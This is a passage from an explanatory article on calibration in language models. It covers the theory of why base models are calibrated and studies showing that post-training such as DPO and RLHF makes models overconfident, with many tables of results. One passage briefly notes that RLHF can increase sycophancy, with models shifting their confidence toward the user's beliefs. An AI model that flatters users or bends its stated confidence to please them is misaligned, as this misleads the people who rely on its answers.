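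For a model that is 70% confident and 60% accurate, the best factor is 0.643, which reduces the semantic confidence to 0.6. This lowers the loss by 0.023 nats per response, the same amount as in the two-outcome example in the previous section. Grouping doesn't reduce the incentive to be calibrated, however many wordings each answer has.

### Making the correction one token at a time

A language model has no setting for the probability of a meaning. It can only change the probabilities of next tokens, beginning with the first token of the response. Nakkiran and colleagues derive the change it would have to make. At each step, let g be the probability that the response will end up in the largest group if a given token comes next. The new probability of that token is proportional to

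old probability × (1 + (s − 1) × g).

The table applies this rule with s = 0.643 to the first token of an answer to the Suez Canal question. The numbers are invented, and each year counts as one token.

| First token | Old probability | Chance that the answer will be 1869 | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1869" | 0.35 | 1 | 0.30 |
| "It" | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| "1859" | 0.15 | 0 | 0.20 |

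The probability of "It" stays the same because that opening is equally likely whichever year follows. If the model begins with "It", the same rule lowers the chance of 1869 from 0.70 to 0.60 at later tokens. The total probability of answering 1869 falls from 0.70 to 0.30 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.60, as intended.

To follow this rule, the model needs the values in the third column. It only needs to know how likely it is to say 1869, not when the canal opened. The theory's central claim is therefore that a base model should be semantically calibrated if it can predict the distribution of its own answers before it starts writing. A model can plausibly do this for a trivia question, but for a problem that takes a page of working, it usually can't predict the result until it has done the working.

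### Which steps have proofs

The full argument contains both theorems and conjectures.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over groups exactly when no adjustment in the family lowers its loss | Proved |
| If the model can compute g at each step, a small addition to the network can make the adjustments | Proved |
| Adjustments that need only a small addition are also easy to learn during training | Conjectured |
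| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the loss | Assumed, with proofs only for idealised training |
| Predicting the distribution of answers from the question alone is a good enough test of the condition | Simplification for experiments |

The second and third steps differ because a network may be able to represent a function that gradient descent does not find. The fourth step is the assumption about local loss optimality from the previous section, applied to adjustments of whole responses. Nakkiran and colleagues add that a model should be able to recognise which set a question comes from if it is to be calibrated on several sets of test questions at once. This is easy when one set contains trivia and another arithmetic.

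The argument applies only to confidence in the most common answer. To be calibrated on the probabilities of all the answers together, a model would need to be optimal with respect to a far larger family of adjustments, which is too large to learn efficiently from samples.

Because the chain of reasoning is incomplete, much of the support for the claim has to come from experiments. Based on the theory, Nakkiran and colleagues expect base models to be calibrated when they answer directly. The theory gives no reason to expect calibration from base models that reason step by step first, or from models later trained on an objective other than log loss. It doesn't rule out calibration in those cases, and it doesn't predict whether a miscalibrated model will be overconfident or underconfident.

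### More than 650 evaluations

Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models and instruct models, which are post-trained to follow instructions. The models came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families and had between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters. The study used four datasets, none of them multiple-choice. GSM8K contains primary-school mathematics word problems, and OpenMathInstruct-2 contains mostly competition-level mathematics problems. TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions, and SimpleQA's creators selected theirs to be hard for OpenAI's models.

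Every prompt contained five solved examples in one of three styles. The "concise" style gives a word, phrase or number, the "sentence" style gives a complete sentence, and the chain-of-thought style, used only for mathematics, gives reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers varied the phrasing of the example sentences so that the models would vary theirs. They estimated semantic confidence from 50 responses per question, on up to 10,000 questions from each dataset. They measured the error with SmoothECE, with the smoothing width fixed at 0.05 to make the results easier to compare with binned ECE.

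Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, whether in a single word or a full sentence. This held on all four datasets and for models with fewer than a billion parameters. A full sentence allows many more wordings than a single word, so if calibration depended on the probabilities of particular wordings, it should have been worse for full sentences.

Many of the instruct models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. In one family with a common base model, the DPO version was much worse calibrated than the version trained with SFT alone. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the loss of calibration to instruction tuning by reinforcement learning in the November 2025 version of their paper, but refer more broadly to instruction-tuning procedures in their ICLR 2026 abstract.

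### Can a model predict its own answers?

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the theory's central condition without using any correct answers. They trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. They collected 50 answers from the original model to each of a set of GSM8K questions, then trained the adapter to produce those answers immediately. For chain-of-thought responses, this meant producing the model's final answer without first generating the reasoning.

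They scored each adapter on 2,000 held-out questions by the divergence between its distribution of answers and the original model's. This divergence equals the adapter's log loss minus the entropy of the original model's answers, so a value near zero means the adapter predicts the answers as well as possible. They tested five Qwen2.5 base models, from 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, in all three styles.

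Models whose answers the adapter could predict well were also well calibrated. Divergence and calibration error were both high in the chain-of-thought cases and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This supports the theory, but there were only 15 cases, all from one model family and one dataset. Most of the pattern also comes from the difference between reasoning and answering directly, which could affect calibration for other reasons. The smallest model's sentence answers are stronger evidence, because they were hard for the adapter to predict and poorly calibrated even though the model wasn't prompted to reason.

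Other experiments also suggest that models have some information about their answers in advance. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, studied semantic entropy, which measures how widely a model's responses spread over different meanings. They trained linear classifiers on a model's internal values at the last token of the question, before the model began its response, and the classifiers could predict whether the semantic entropy would be high or low. This is a weaker ability than the theory requires, because it covers how widely the responses spread but not which answers are likely.

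Kadavath and colleagues had earlier trained models to estimate, from the question alone, how often their sampled answers would be right. The models needed this explicit training to make the estimates, which were very well calibrated on new TriviaQA questions (AUROC 0.864 for the largest model) but often poorly calibrated on other kinds of task.

### Base models that reason first

On both mathematics datasets, base models that were calibrated when answering directly became underconfident when they reasoned step by step, so mathematics itself was not the cause. Nakkiran and colleagues explain the GSM8K result by noting that the most common answer among the 50 responses is almost always right but often has only a weak plurality. Suppose 30 responses reach the right answer and the other 20 make assorted mistakes, giving a semantic confidence of 0.60. If nearly every question looks like this,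 the most common answer is right nearly 100% of the time, and the model is underconfident by about 0.40.

Pretraining can leave an error this large in place because local loss optimality means only that no easily obtained savings remain. Raising the probability of the right answer from 0.60 to nearly 1 would save about 0.5 nats per problem, far more than the saving in the earlier example. But from the first words, the model would have to favour the lines of reasoning that lead to the most common answer, before it can identify them. By the time the answer is clear, the working has usually settled it, so little probability is left to move.

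Reasoning can also make a model look overconfident if researchers measure its confidence differently. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* reports confidently wrong answers when models write an explanation before answering. Once an explanation points to one answer, the model gives that answer a high probability, even if the explanation is mistaken. Semantic confidence can still be low, with only a weak plurality for the most common answer, because it compares the answers from many separate explanations, which may disagree.

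*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) found a similar split in models that take both images and text. Reasoning worsened the calibration of token probabilities in most settings, raising one model's ECE on a set of visual mathematics problems from 0.047 to 0.200. But it improved the calibration of agreement among samples in all 16 combinations of model and dataset that allowed a comparison.

The improvement in the calibration of agreement and the seemingly conflicting result for base models could both occur because reasoning lowers agreement relative to accuracy. This would improve the calibration of an overconfident model but make a calibrated base model underconfident. The outcome also depends on the problems. With reasoning, the instruct models in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests were underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

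### Does calibration improve with size?

Kadavath and colleagues found that the probabilities models assign to answer options became better calibrated as the models grew. For semantic confidence, Nakkiran and colleagues found no relation between a base model's calibration error and its accuracy. They used accuracy as a stand-in for scale because developers often don't publish training details.

Even for option probabilities, the benefit of size is no longer consistent. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a smaller and a larger base model from each of three families on MMLU, with these values of ECE:

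| Family | Parameters | Option probabilities | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 0.066 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 0.057 | 0.027 |
| Qwen3 | 4 billion | 0.043 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3 | 30 billion | 0.040 | 0.133 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 0.103 | 0.043 |

Size made little difference to the option probabilities of Llama and Qwen, and the larger Gemma model was worse than the smaller one on both measures. These values are not directly comparable with those of Kadavath and colleagues, whose ECE covers only the top answer, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues include the probabilities of all four options. Those probabilities sum to 1 and exactly one option is right, so average confidence and average accuracy are both always 0.25, and the ECE is usually lower.

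The two sets of results may also cover different parts of the same curve. The smallest model tested in 2022 had 800 million parameters, while the smallest in 2026 had 4 billion, and newer small models usually train on much more text than older ones. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that calibration improved as pretraining went on. If most of the gain comes early, recent models may already have had most of it at 4 billion parameters.

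That would not explain why even very small models have calibrated semantic confidence. The lettered format may be part of the reason, because a model has to connect each letter with the text of its option. A small model may do this poorly even if it can give a sensible range of answers in its own words. In the theory, calibration also doesn't depend directly on accuracy. A small model whose guesses would be spread over many answers only has to predict that spread. Size can still matter indirectly, as it may have for the 0.5-billion-parameter model that answered in sentences.

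For long generated texts, the effect of model size depends on the kind of text. Cao and colleagues modeled the gap between entropy and log loss as a power of model size. The exponent was about −0.05 for encyclopedia articles and stories, so a tenfold increase in size would shrink the gap by only about 11%. For computer code it was about −0.3, so the same increase would halve the gap. They suggest that rare words cause the difference. After a model generates a token it has seldom seen in training, the text that follows can become incoherent, and ordinary prose has many more rare words than code. Larger models train on more text, but that text also contains new rare words.

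## How much calibration is lost after post-training

In 2023, OpenAI published reliability diagrams for the base and post-trained versions of GPT-4 on the same subset of MMLU. The diagrams include the probabilities of all four labels, A to D, on every question. The base model's ECE was 0.007 and the post-trained model's was 0.074, about ten times as high. The post-trained model's diagram is labeled "ppo", for proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm often used in RLHF.

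An ECE of 0.074 looks small, partly because the calculation includes all four options. On this measure, a model that always gave one option a probability of 1 would have an ECE of half its error rate, so it would score 0.074 if it were right 85% of the time. Base GPT-4 was right on 86.4% of MMLU, so the post-trained model may have been nearly as overconfident as its accuracy allowed. This comparison is rough because the plots don't give the accuracy on the subset. The two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, so the post-trained model had not simply become worse at answering.

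OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, architecture, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. The caption to the plots omits the number of questions in the subset and the prompt format. Outside researchers therefore can't tell how much of the change came from RLHF, any earlier fine-tuning, or the prompt format. Models with published weights allow closer comparisons.

### Six pairs of models on MMLU

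Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured option probabilities for six base models and their instruct versions. They tested each instruct model twice, once with the plain-text prompt they gave the base model and once with the instruct model's chat template, which marks the user's and the assistant's parts of a conversation.

| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, instruct with template | ECE, base | ECE, instruct with plain prompt | ECE, instruct with template |
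|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

With the plain prompt, post-training on average raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points, ECE by 0.131 and the Brier score by 0.065. Using the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points, ECE by 0.027 and the Brier score by 0.015. The changed weights therefore account for about five-sixths of the total rise in ECE. ECE rose even though higher accuracy had lowered its maximum possible value.

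These ECE values are probably not on the same scale as GPT-4's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues say their scores cover all four options, but the smaller Gemma model's results don't fit that description. With the template, it got 41.9% of the questions wrong and had a Brier score of 0.416. At that accuracy, a Brier score averaged over all four options could not exceed 0.32. If only the top answer were scored, a model with the same error rate that was always certain would have an ECE and a Brier score of 0.419, close to the printed values. Scoring only the top answer roughly doubles the measured overconfidence in top answers, so GPT-4's 0.074 would correspond to about 0.15, within the range of the table.

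The test also seems to have been small. Fifteen of the eighteen accuracies for the six models match multiples of 1/285, which would be consistent with a test of five questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, chance can give a perfectly calibrated model an ECE of several hundredths. Some of the base models may be better calibrated than they appear, and the rise of 0.05 for the larger Llama model is uncertain. The rises of 0.20 for Qwen3 4B and 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B are too large to be due to chance.

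Asking the models about their confidence gave a similar result. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options as a proposed answer and asked whether it was right. For P(True), average ECE rose from 0.096 in the base models to 0.288 in the instruct models with the template. For stated percentages, it rose from 0.393 to 0.608. A model that expressed full confidence in every option would have an ECE of 0.75 in this test. The template itself had mixed effects here, improving the calibration of P(True) in three of the six instruct models.

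### Confidence in an answer depends on who gives it

The chat template also lets researchers change who appears to have given an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was. They measured confidence with P(True), percentages, and seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

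| Measure on MMLU | Average rise in confidence when the assistant gives the answer | Average rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.158 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| Phrases | 0.268 | 0.261 |

Confidence was higher for the assistant's answer for every model on every measure. The effect also appeared on GSM8K, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without listed options. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 showed the same effect on MMLU, with confidence 0.076 to 0.222 higher for answers in the assistant's part.

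Sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, would produce the opposite pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that RLHF can increase it, causing models to adjust their confidence to the user's beliefs. In this experiment, any such tendency was weaker than the preference for the assistant's own answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call that preference an ownership bias and suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is right.

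On the multiple-choice questions, though, the researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the model's answer, so the model had not chosen most of the answers attributed to it. The prompts also differed in wording. For percentages, one used "your answer" and the other "the answer", which could affect the reply.

The lower ECE for the user's answers doesn't necessarily mean better judgement either. Only one of the four options is right, so the confidences in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the measure, they added up to between 198% and 315% for the assistant's answers and between 135% and 243% for the user's. With totals this far above 100%, almost anything that lowers confidence will improve calibration, even if it lowers confidence in right and wrong answers equally.

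### Near-certain errors on factual questions

Multiple-choice tests leave out the more common case, where a model has to produce the answer itself. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared five pairs of models on 22,267 short factual questions, 12,509 from PopQA, which has many questions about little-known people and works, and 9,758 from TriviaQA. Each model generated one answer by taking the most likely token at every step. Its confidence was a kind of average of the answer's token probabilities.

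The last two columns below, calculated from their counts, show how often answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were wrong.

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, instruct | Wrong answers at 0.95 or above, base | Same, instruct | Error rate at 0.95 or above, base | Same, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.097 | 0.378 | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.042 | 0.400 | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
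| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.018 | 0.262 | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.017 | 0.264 | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.066 | 0.371 | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Near-certain errors rose by a factor of 10 to 35, partly because the instruct models gave high confidence to far more answers, including right ones. The error rate among high-confidence answers removes that effect. In a calibrated model, no more than 5% of answers given at least 0.95 confidence should be wrong. All five base models met this standard, while the instruct models got a tenth to a quarter of such answers wrong.

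Two annotators checked 500 of these errors and confirmed that 98.6% were factual errors rather than grading mistakes. The errors were most common for moderately obscure subjects, whose Wikipedia pages had between 10 and 10,000 views a month. The same wrong name recurred for 68.4% of the errors when Huang and colleagues sampled ten new responses at a temperature of 0.7.

### Changed weights or chat formatting?

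A base model and an instruct model usually receive different prompts, so a difference in confidence could come from the prompt. Huang and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by counting near-certain errors under three conditions:

- The base model received an instruction to give only the name, two solved examples and the question.
- The instruct model received the same instruction and the question inside its chat template, without the examples.
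- The instruct model received only the question, between the labels "Q:" and "A:".

| Model | Base | Instruct, chat template | Instruct, bare question | Share of the rise that remained without the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

Even with the bare question, the instruct models made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models. But the last column, calculated from Huang and colleagues' counts, shows that most of the increase for Llama and Qwen disappeared when the template was removed. This does not support their conclusion that the changed weights account for most of the overconfidence.

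The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the weights from that of the prompt. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base model's, but their appendix shows that it lacks the instruction and two examples in the base model's prompt. These can change the length and style of an answer, which in turn changes the probabilities of its tokens. The MMLU comparison is cleaner because the base and instruct models received the same plain prompt, and there the weights mattered far more than the prompt. For answers that a model writes itself, it remains unclear how much each contributes.

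### Problems with the confidence measure and the counts

For an answer with T tokens, Huang and colleagues define confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T)^(1/T)

Confidence computed as the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities depends on the answer's length, so it can differ from the probability of the answer. Suppose a model gives the first token of each of two names a probability of 0.5. If its answer is one of those tokens alone, its confidence is 0.5. If the token is part of a 14-token sentence in which every other token has a probability of 1, its confidence is 0.95, although the probability of the name is still 0.5.

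Longer answers can also have lower confidence, because even their ordinary words have alternatives. A fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B that tended to answer in full sentences made 13 errors with confidence of at least 0.95, while its base model made 186. When Huang and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.80, the fine-tuned version had more such errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

Some of the gap between Huang and colleagues' base and instruct models could also come from giving the models different prompts, since Kim and Kang found that token scores depend on the preceding text.

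The instruct models in the main comparison were also 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate than their base models, which is unusual and may be partly due to the missing examples. The drop in accuracy alone could explain roughly a fifth to two-fifths of the increases in ECE.

But in the paper's breakdown by dataset, the instruct models were more accurate than the base models, by 9 to 15 points. The numbers of near-certain errors differ as well:

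| Model | Main comparison, base to instruct | Sum over the two datasets, base to instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 to 1,366 (14-fold) | 63 to 1,630 (26-fold) |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 to 1,768 (35-fold) | 92 to 924 (10-fold) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 to 596 (16-fold) | 23 to 672 (29-fold) |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 to 2,061 (20-fold) | 113 to 1,130 (10-fold) |

The two sets of figures differ even though they are supposed to describe the same models on the same questions, so they can't both come from the same runs. The size of the increase for any one model is therefore unreliable, including the often-quoted factor of 35 for Qwen3 8B. The evidence that there was an increase is stronger, because near-certain errors rose at least tenfold for every model in both versions. ECE also rose for every model on both datasets in the breakdown. Accuracy improved there, so lower accuracy can't be the main explanation.

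### Sensitivity to paraphrase

If a model's confidence reflects its knowledge, rewording a question should not change its answers much. Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mapping from Meaning* using the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They collected 12 responses per question, either all to one wording or spread over two to six paraphrases, and measured uncertainty by how widely the responses differed in meaning.

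| Dataset | Model | AUROC, one wording | AUROC, six paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Base | 0.875 | 0.881 |
| TriviaQA | Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 |
| Natural Questions | Base | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Natural Questions | Chat | 0.681 | 0.731 |

When each prompt had a single wording, the spread of responses predicted errors better for the base model than for the chat model. Paraphrasing the prompts closed about half of this gap on both datasets but hardly affected the base model's results. When the chat model gives twelve similar responses, the similarity may therefore be partly due to the prompt's particular wording.

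Cox and colleagues also calculated how much of the total spread came from differences between paraphrases. Some of this share is due to chance, because each paraphrase receives only a few responses. With two paraphrases and six responses to each, a model unaffected by wording would have a share of about 17%. The base model's share was 34% on TriviaQA and 26% on Natural Questions, compared with 38% and 32% for the chat model. The chat model had the higher share at every number of paraphrases tested, although the difference was only about one percentage point with six paraphrases.

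Cox and colleagues call their AUROC results calibration, but AUROC measures discrimination. The experiment doesn't show whether the chat model was overconfident, but it does suggest that post-training can cause a loss that rescaling the confidence values would not repair. This evidence comes from one pair of models released in 2023.

### How much the loss varies

Calibration was worse after post-training in every pair of models tested for it here, on both multiple-choice and open questions. A related change also appears in tasks with no right answer. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could choose outputs at random with specified probabilities. It measured error as total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the target probabilities and the actual frequencies. The average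 error was higher in the instruct version than in the base model, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models were also unreliable, and all three failed both tasks with five possible outputs.

The size of the loss depends heavily on the test. In the two 2026 calibration studies, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE rose by 0.10 on MMLU and by 0.24 in the main comparison on factual questions. The studies used different questions, prompts and definitions of confidence, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much calibration the model lost.

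On MMLU, the loss also varied between models. ECE rose by 0.05 for Llama 3.1 70B and by 0.36 for Gemma 3 4B. In each of the three families, the larger model lost about half as much as the smaller one, or less. Most of that advantage comes from higher accuracy. If the scores do cover only top answers, each instruct model's ECE can be compared with its error rate, which is the ECE it would have if it were always certain:

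| Family | Smaller model, ECE as a share of error rate | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54% | 53% |
| Qwen3 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemma 3 | 101% | 96% |

By this measure, overconfidence varied widely between model families but little with size within a family. The Gemma models were about as overconfident as models that are always certain, and the Llama models were about half as overconfident. Differences in how developers post-train their models could explain the gap, but comparing only a base model with its finished version can't show which stage is responsible.

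## Which stage of post-training causes the loss

Researchers separate the effects of the stages by measuring a model's calibration at successive checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Some developers publish checkpoints from after SFT and after preference training, and some researchers run the stages themselves. Two studies using this method attribute the loss to different stages.

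### Two conflicting answers

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* attributes the loss to instruction tuning. The researchers trained a base model, LLaMA-7B, on two sets of example responses. The first, Alpaca, has 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model generated, starting from 175 tasks written by people. The second was 11,000 examples taken from OpenAssistant, which volunteers created. The researchers cut the two sets to the same size for the comparison and trained for three epochs, or passes through the data. They then measured ECE on ordinary text, on names in Wikipedia passages and on MMLU.

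Full fine-tuning on Alpaca harmed calibration the most, and in almost every run calibration got worse as training went on. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA after one epoch, but its ECE then rose quickly. Training only a LoRA adapter reduced the harm, and with it extra epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001. Accuracy stayed roughly stable, so most of the change was in confidence.

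The researchers then trained the Alpaca model with PPO for three epochs, using a reward model based on GPT-4's rankings of responses. This did not significantly raise ECE any further.

Nakkiran and colleagues found nearly the reverse with Mistral 7B. They compared the base model with an SFT version and a version that had both SFT and DPO, both trained with the public recipe for the chat model Zephyr. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT versions were better calibrated. Their theory predicts this, because SFT uses a proper scoring rule and DPO does not.

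These results conflict less than they seem. The PPO run trained only a LoRA adapter, and LoRA had already limited the damage during SFT, so PPO with full fine-tuning might have done more harm. The run also started from the Alpaca model, which had already lost calibration and may have had less left to lose. Finally, the LLaMA experiments measured the probability of a single token, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured semantic confidence.

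The amount of preference training may matter too. Huang and colleagues repeated DPO on the same preference data for ten epochs, starting from a version of Mistral 7B that already followed instructions. Before DPO, the model gave 1,615 wrong answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 on their 22,267 factual questions. One epoch barely changed the number, but eight raised it by about half:

| DPO epochs | Accuracy | Near-certain errors | ECE |
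|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 |

Two tables in the paper differ for the second, third and fifth epochs, but they match on the error counts shown here. ECE rose by 0.128 between the first and tenth epochs. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, the fall in accuracy would account for about 0.047 of that rise and higher confidence for the rest. A short or gentle round of preference training can therefore look harmless even if a longer one harms calibration.

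### Tülu 3 through three stages

Tülu 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, has a longer sequence of post-training stages. Its developers trained the base model Llama 3.1 8B with SFT on about 940,000 examples, then with DPO, and finally with RLVR. Huang and colleagues tested the checkpoint from each stage on their full set of factual questions. The second and fourth columns below are calculated from their results.

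| Checkpoint | Share of answers with confidence of at least 0.95 | Near-certain errors | Error rate among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 63 | 4.2% |
| SFT | 14.4% | 258 | 8.0% |
| DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 11.6% |
| RLVR | 28.5% | 852 | 13.5% |

Answers averaged about three tokens at every stage, so differences in length can't explain the trend. The base model's error rate was within the 5% that calibration allows in this range, but the SFT model's exceeded that limit.

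Which stage looks worst depends on the measure. DPO added the most near-certain errors, 363 of the increase of 789. But the error rate rose about as much during SFT (3.8 percentage points) as during DPO (3.6 points), and less during RLVR (1.9 points). DPO's count is larger partly because DPO also raised confidence in many right answers.

The effect of the SFT step is the least certain of the three. If Huang and colleagues gave the base and post-trained models different prompts, as in their other comparisons, some of the change from base to SFT comes from the prompt. They also don't report accuracy or ECE for each stage, so these results cover only the most confident answers.

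In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested Tülu 3 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other sets. The version they label as DPO had an ECE of 0.195 and an accuracy of 62.3%. On a separate set of school science questions, it had an ECE of 0.121 and an accuracy of 78.1%. In both cases, ECE was a little over half the error rate, so the model was about half as overconfident as an equally accurate model that is always certain.

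These measurements confirm that the later Tülu 3 models are overconfident on multiple-choice questions too, but they don't show how much each stage contributes, because the table has no row for the base or SFT model. A footnote also links the "DPO" model to the checkpoint that Huang and colleagues list as the final one, after RLVR, so the result may include the effect of all three stages.

Vicuna 7B, another model in that table, may be evidence about SFT alone. Xiao and colleagues say it had RLHF, but their appendix describes it only as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations shared by users, which is SFT. Its ECE was 0.142, about 25% of its error rate, compared with 41% to 55% for the three models described as trained with DPO. Vicuna comes from a different base model and was much less accurate, so this is only weak evidence that SFT does less harm.

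### Zephyr and the problem of long answers

Huang and colleagues also followed Mistral 7B through the published Zephyr checkpoints. Near-certain errors rose from 13 after SFT to 655 after DPO. But the SFT count was low because the model answered in full sentences, so it is a poor baseline for judging DPO.

Length can also distort the DPO count in the other direction. The DPO model's wrong answers averaged 41 tokens. If one token in a 41-token answer has a probability of 0.12 and all the others have a probability of 1, the answer's confidence is still 0.95. Some of the 655 errors may therefore be long sentences around a name the model was unsure of.

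The probabilities of the first token avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues measured the entropy of these probabilities, which is high when many first tokens are plausible, and the difference in logits between the two most likely tokens. The last column below converts that difference into a ratio of probabilities.

| Sequence | Checkpoint | Entropy of first token (nats) | Likeliest token compared with the next |
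|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Base | 3.15 | 4.9 times as likely |
| Mistral 7B | SFT | 1.98 | 4.3 times |
| Mistral 7B | DPO | 0.70 | 47 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Base | 3.63 | 3.5 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 2.82 | 4.3 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 2.15 | 5.9 times |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RLVR | 1.94 | 7.6 times |

In the Mistral sequence, SFT reduced the number of plausible openings without making the most likely one stand out more. DPO then made that opening dominate. This agrees with what Nakkiran and colleagues found for their Zephyr models and contradicts Huang and colleagues' statement that every stage sharpens the probabilities on both measures.

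First-token probabilities are an imperfect guide to calibration. When a model answers in a sentence, its first token is often a word such as "The", and high confidence in that word is not evidence that the model knows the answer. First-token entropy also falls when a model learns to begin with the name it was asked for, even if only the format of its answers has changed.

### Where Olmo 3 loses variety

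Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied 13 checkpoints of Olmo 3, a family of 7-billion-parameter models with public weights and training data. They generated 16 outputs for each prompt and measured how much these differed in meaning, using a second model that represents each text as a list of numbers. They didn't measure calibration. Their 15 tasks include summaries, mathematics, code and stories.

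All the checkpoints come from one base model but follow three lines of training. The Think models learn to reason at length before answering, and their SFT data contain about 2.3 million reasoning examples from just two other models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data come from a wider range of sources. The RL-Zero models are trained with reinforcement learning alone, without SFT or DPO. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

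| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The Think and Instruct models ended with similar variety but lost it at different stages. Karouzos and colleagues link the difference to the data, since both lines used the same sequence of methods. The Instruct line also started its SFT from the Think model that had already been through SFT, rather than from the base model. This second round of SFT raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's level. SFT on broader data can therefore restore variety as well as remove it, although some of the recovery may come from retraining a model that had become very uniform.

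The RL-Zero result suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always remove much variety when applied directly to the base model. But averages over 15 tasks can hide large changes on individual tasks. On GSM8K, the reinforcement learning stage of the Instruct line removed 37% of the base model's variety. Changing the output format alone doesn't restore the lost variety. When Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models answer without reasoning, variety on most tasks stayed as low as before.

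### Why lost variety is not lost calibration

Variety and calibration are related because a model's semantic confidence rises when its answers become more alike. Whether this makes the model overconfident depends on how its accuracy changes.

Suppose a base model's most common answer appears in 60% of its responses and is right 60% of the time. After post-training, the most common answer appears in 90% of responses, so the model's answers are less varied. The model is still calibrated if that answer is now right 90% of the time, but if it is still right only 60% of the time, the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. A base model that reasons step by step may even become better calibrated as its answers become less varied, because it starts out underconfident.

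Part of Olmo's loss of variety is harmless. On GSM8K, the base model was right in 56% of single attempts and the Think model in 93%, but every model solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts. Training had mostly made right answers more reliable. To separate this effect from real narrowing, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct outputs only. 83% of the loss remained on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

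Their measure also captures differences unrelated to confidence in a fact. Sixteen stories can become more alike without any of them being wrong, and two solutions to a mathematics problem can use different methods but reach the same number. The Olmo results show at which stages the models' outputs become less varied, but they would show where calibration was lost only if accuracy did not rise as much as agreement at those stages.

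### How log loss can lead to overconfidence in SFT

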